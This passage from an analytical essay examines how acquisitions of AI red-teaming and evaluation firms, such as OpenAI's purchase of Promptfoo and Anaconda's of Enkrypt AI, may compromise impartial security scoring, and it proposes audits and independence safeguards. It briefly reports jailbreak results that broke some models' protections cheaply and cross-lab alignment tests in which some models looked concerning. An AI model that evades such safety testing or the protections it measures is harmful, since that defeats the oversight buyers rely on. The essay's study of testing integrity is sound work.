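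OpenAI seems to have kept both promises for at least the first five months. In April, Promptfoo still offered the code under the MIT licence and advertised side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In August, the example in Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models* tested DeepSeek R1 against OpenAI's own GPT-5.4.

The purchase may also have brought Promptfoo more users. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and advised customers to move to Promptfoo. Customers can run Promptfoo's tests on their own machines and choose which supplier's model to test. Those who switch will find it easier to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's, which gives some support to the optimistic view of these purchases.

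TinyFish, a company newsletter, objected that Promptfoo's default judge already ran on GPT-5 and that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform. The point about the judge is reasonable, since a GPT judge might miss the same problems that a GPT model does. But this can happen without a change of owner. Enkrypt AI, for example, used GPT-4o as a judge in its own research in 2024. Worried users can have another company's model judge the same answers and compare the scores.

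TinyFish also pointed out that copying open-source code is much easier than moving a community of 248 contributors. Likewise, if Anaconda lost interest in Enkrypt AI's free gateway, somebody else would have to maintain the code.

What happened to Promptfoo's published results is less clear. Before the sale, Promptfoo's *Foundation Model Security Reports* covered models from Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The August guide still directed readers to the reports, so OpenAI apparently hadn't removed the collection. That is mildly reassuring, although OpenAI has the least reason to remove reports on its competitors' weaknesses.

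Humanloop's customers did worse. The company made tools for developing and evaluating AI applications, and its customers included Duolingo and Vanta. Its three founders and several engineers joined Anthropic in August 2025, though Anthropic didn't formally buy the assets, according to Built In's *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*. *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up* reports that Humanloop had told customers in July that it would shut down. Anyone still using it had to find another tool, whichever models they preferred.

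Opaque is also moving to close its business, though its open-source work continues, according to セキュリティ対策Lab's *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (2026). Investors valued it at $300 million earlier in the year, and it already listed Anthropic among its customers and partners, according to Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*.

The clearest example of rivals losing a product comes from outside security. In May 2026, Anthropic bought Stainless, whose software generates the code that connects programs and agents to online services (Anthropic, 2026). Hundreds of companies relied on the software. Anthropic decided to wind down the hosted products, whose customers included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

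The harm visible to outsiders has come from owners closing products. A softened score would be much harder to spot, so the lack of a known example doesn't prove much. Enkrypt AI seems safer from closure than Humanloop was, because Anaconda bought the company to sell its products. Enkrypt AI's controls for Claude Code and Codex were still available in late November. If they fell behind the ones for Kilo, customers would have a reason to worry.

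### Which safeguards would help?

A platform owner can start by publishing its test method, because readers of a score need to know which attacks it used, who or what judged the answers, and how many attempts each attack got. For example, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, which gave success rates from campaigns of up to 200 attempts, with OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which measured resistance to jailbreaks differently. Both approaches are valid, but a buyer can't use the results to rank the two models. A tester can keep some prompts secret during the test so that developers don't train on them, and publish them afterward.

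Outsiders should also be able to repeat the test. Promptfoo makes this fairly easy, because anyone can run the tests from its public reports and email in the results for unlisted models. Repeating the test would help expose a lucky run, such as a measured failure rate of 6% or 7% for an agent that really fails 10% of attacks.

When scores affect purchases, it is better still for the tester to have no product of its own in the comparison. The research organisation FAR.AI attacked four developers' models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It broke the protections on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and the weakest part of Grok's protection cost $24 to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against the attacks FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up of defences that other developers already use, so a company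 with a bad result can see what to fix.

Rivals can also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with several of their models in 2025. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often looked more concerning than the Claude models. A mixed result like this is more believable than one in which the tester's own models win every comparison.

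A third-party auditor could inspect the tests that a company didn't publish. The auditor could also check for favouritism by planting faults, matched for difficulty, in copies of Anaconda's software and other companies' software, then comparing how many Enkrypt AI finds. If Enkrypt AI normally finds 90% of faults but only 70% in Anaconda's products, about 60 planted faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would find it harder to tell whether a manager had asked the team to delay a report. To guard against such delays, Enkrypt AI's researchers would need the right to publish without the sales department's approval.

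Anaconda announced none of these safeguards with the purchase. What it has comes mostly from Enkrypt AI:

| Safeguard | Does Anaconda have it? |
|---|---|
| Published methods | Partly. Enkrypt AI has published research on its red teaming and guardrails, but no full list of its 300 categories and no error rate for the MCP scan. |
| Outside replication | Partly possible. Scan results are public by default, but no outside group seems to have published a check of them. |
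| Third-party audit of the results | None announced. |
| Protection for the testers' independence | None announced. |

Four months is a short time to arrange an audit, and Anaconda may have internal rules that it hasn't published. But it has already used Enkrypt AI's results in its advertising, with one unexplained change in the scan figures, so it is asking outsiders to rely on those results now.

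The most convincing evidence of impartiality would be Anaconda publishing a result that reflected badly on itself. Enkrypt AI could run the same attacks on Kilo, Claude Code and Codex, and let all three developers check the results for mistakes. If Kilo came last and Anaconda still published the ranking on its website, customers would have much more reason to trust its later rankings.
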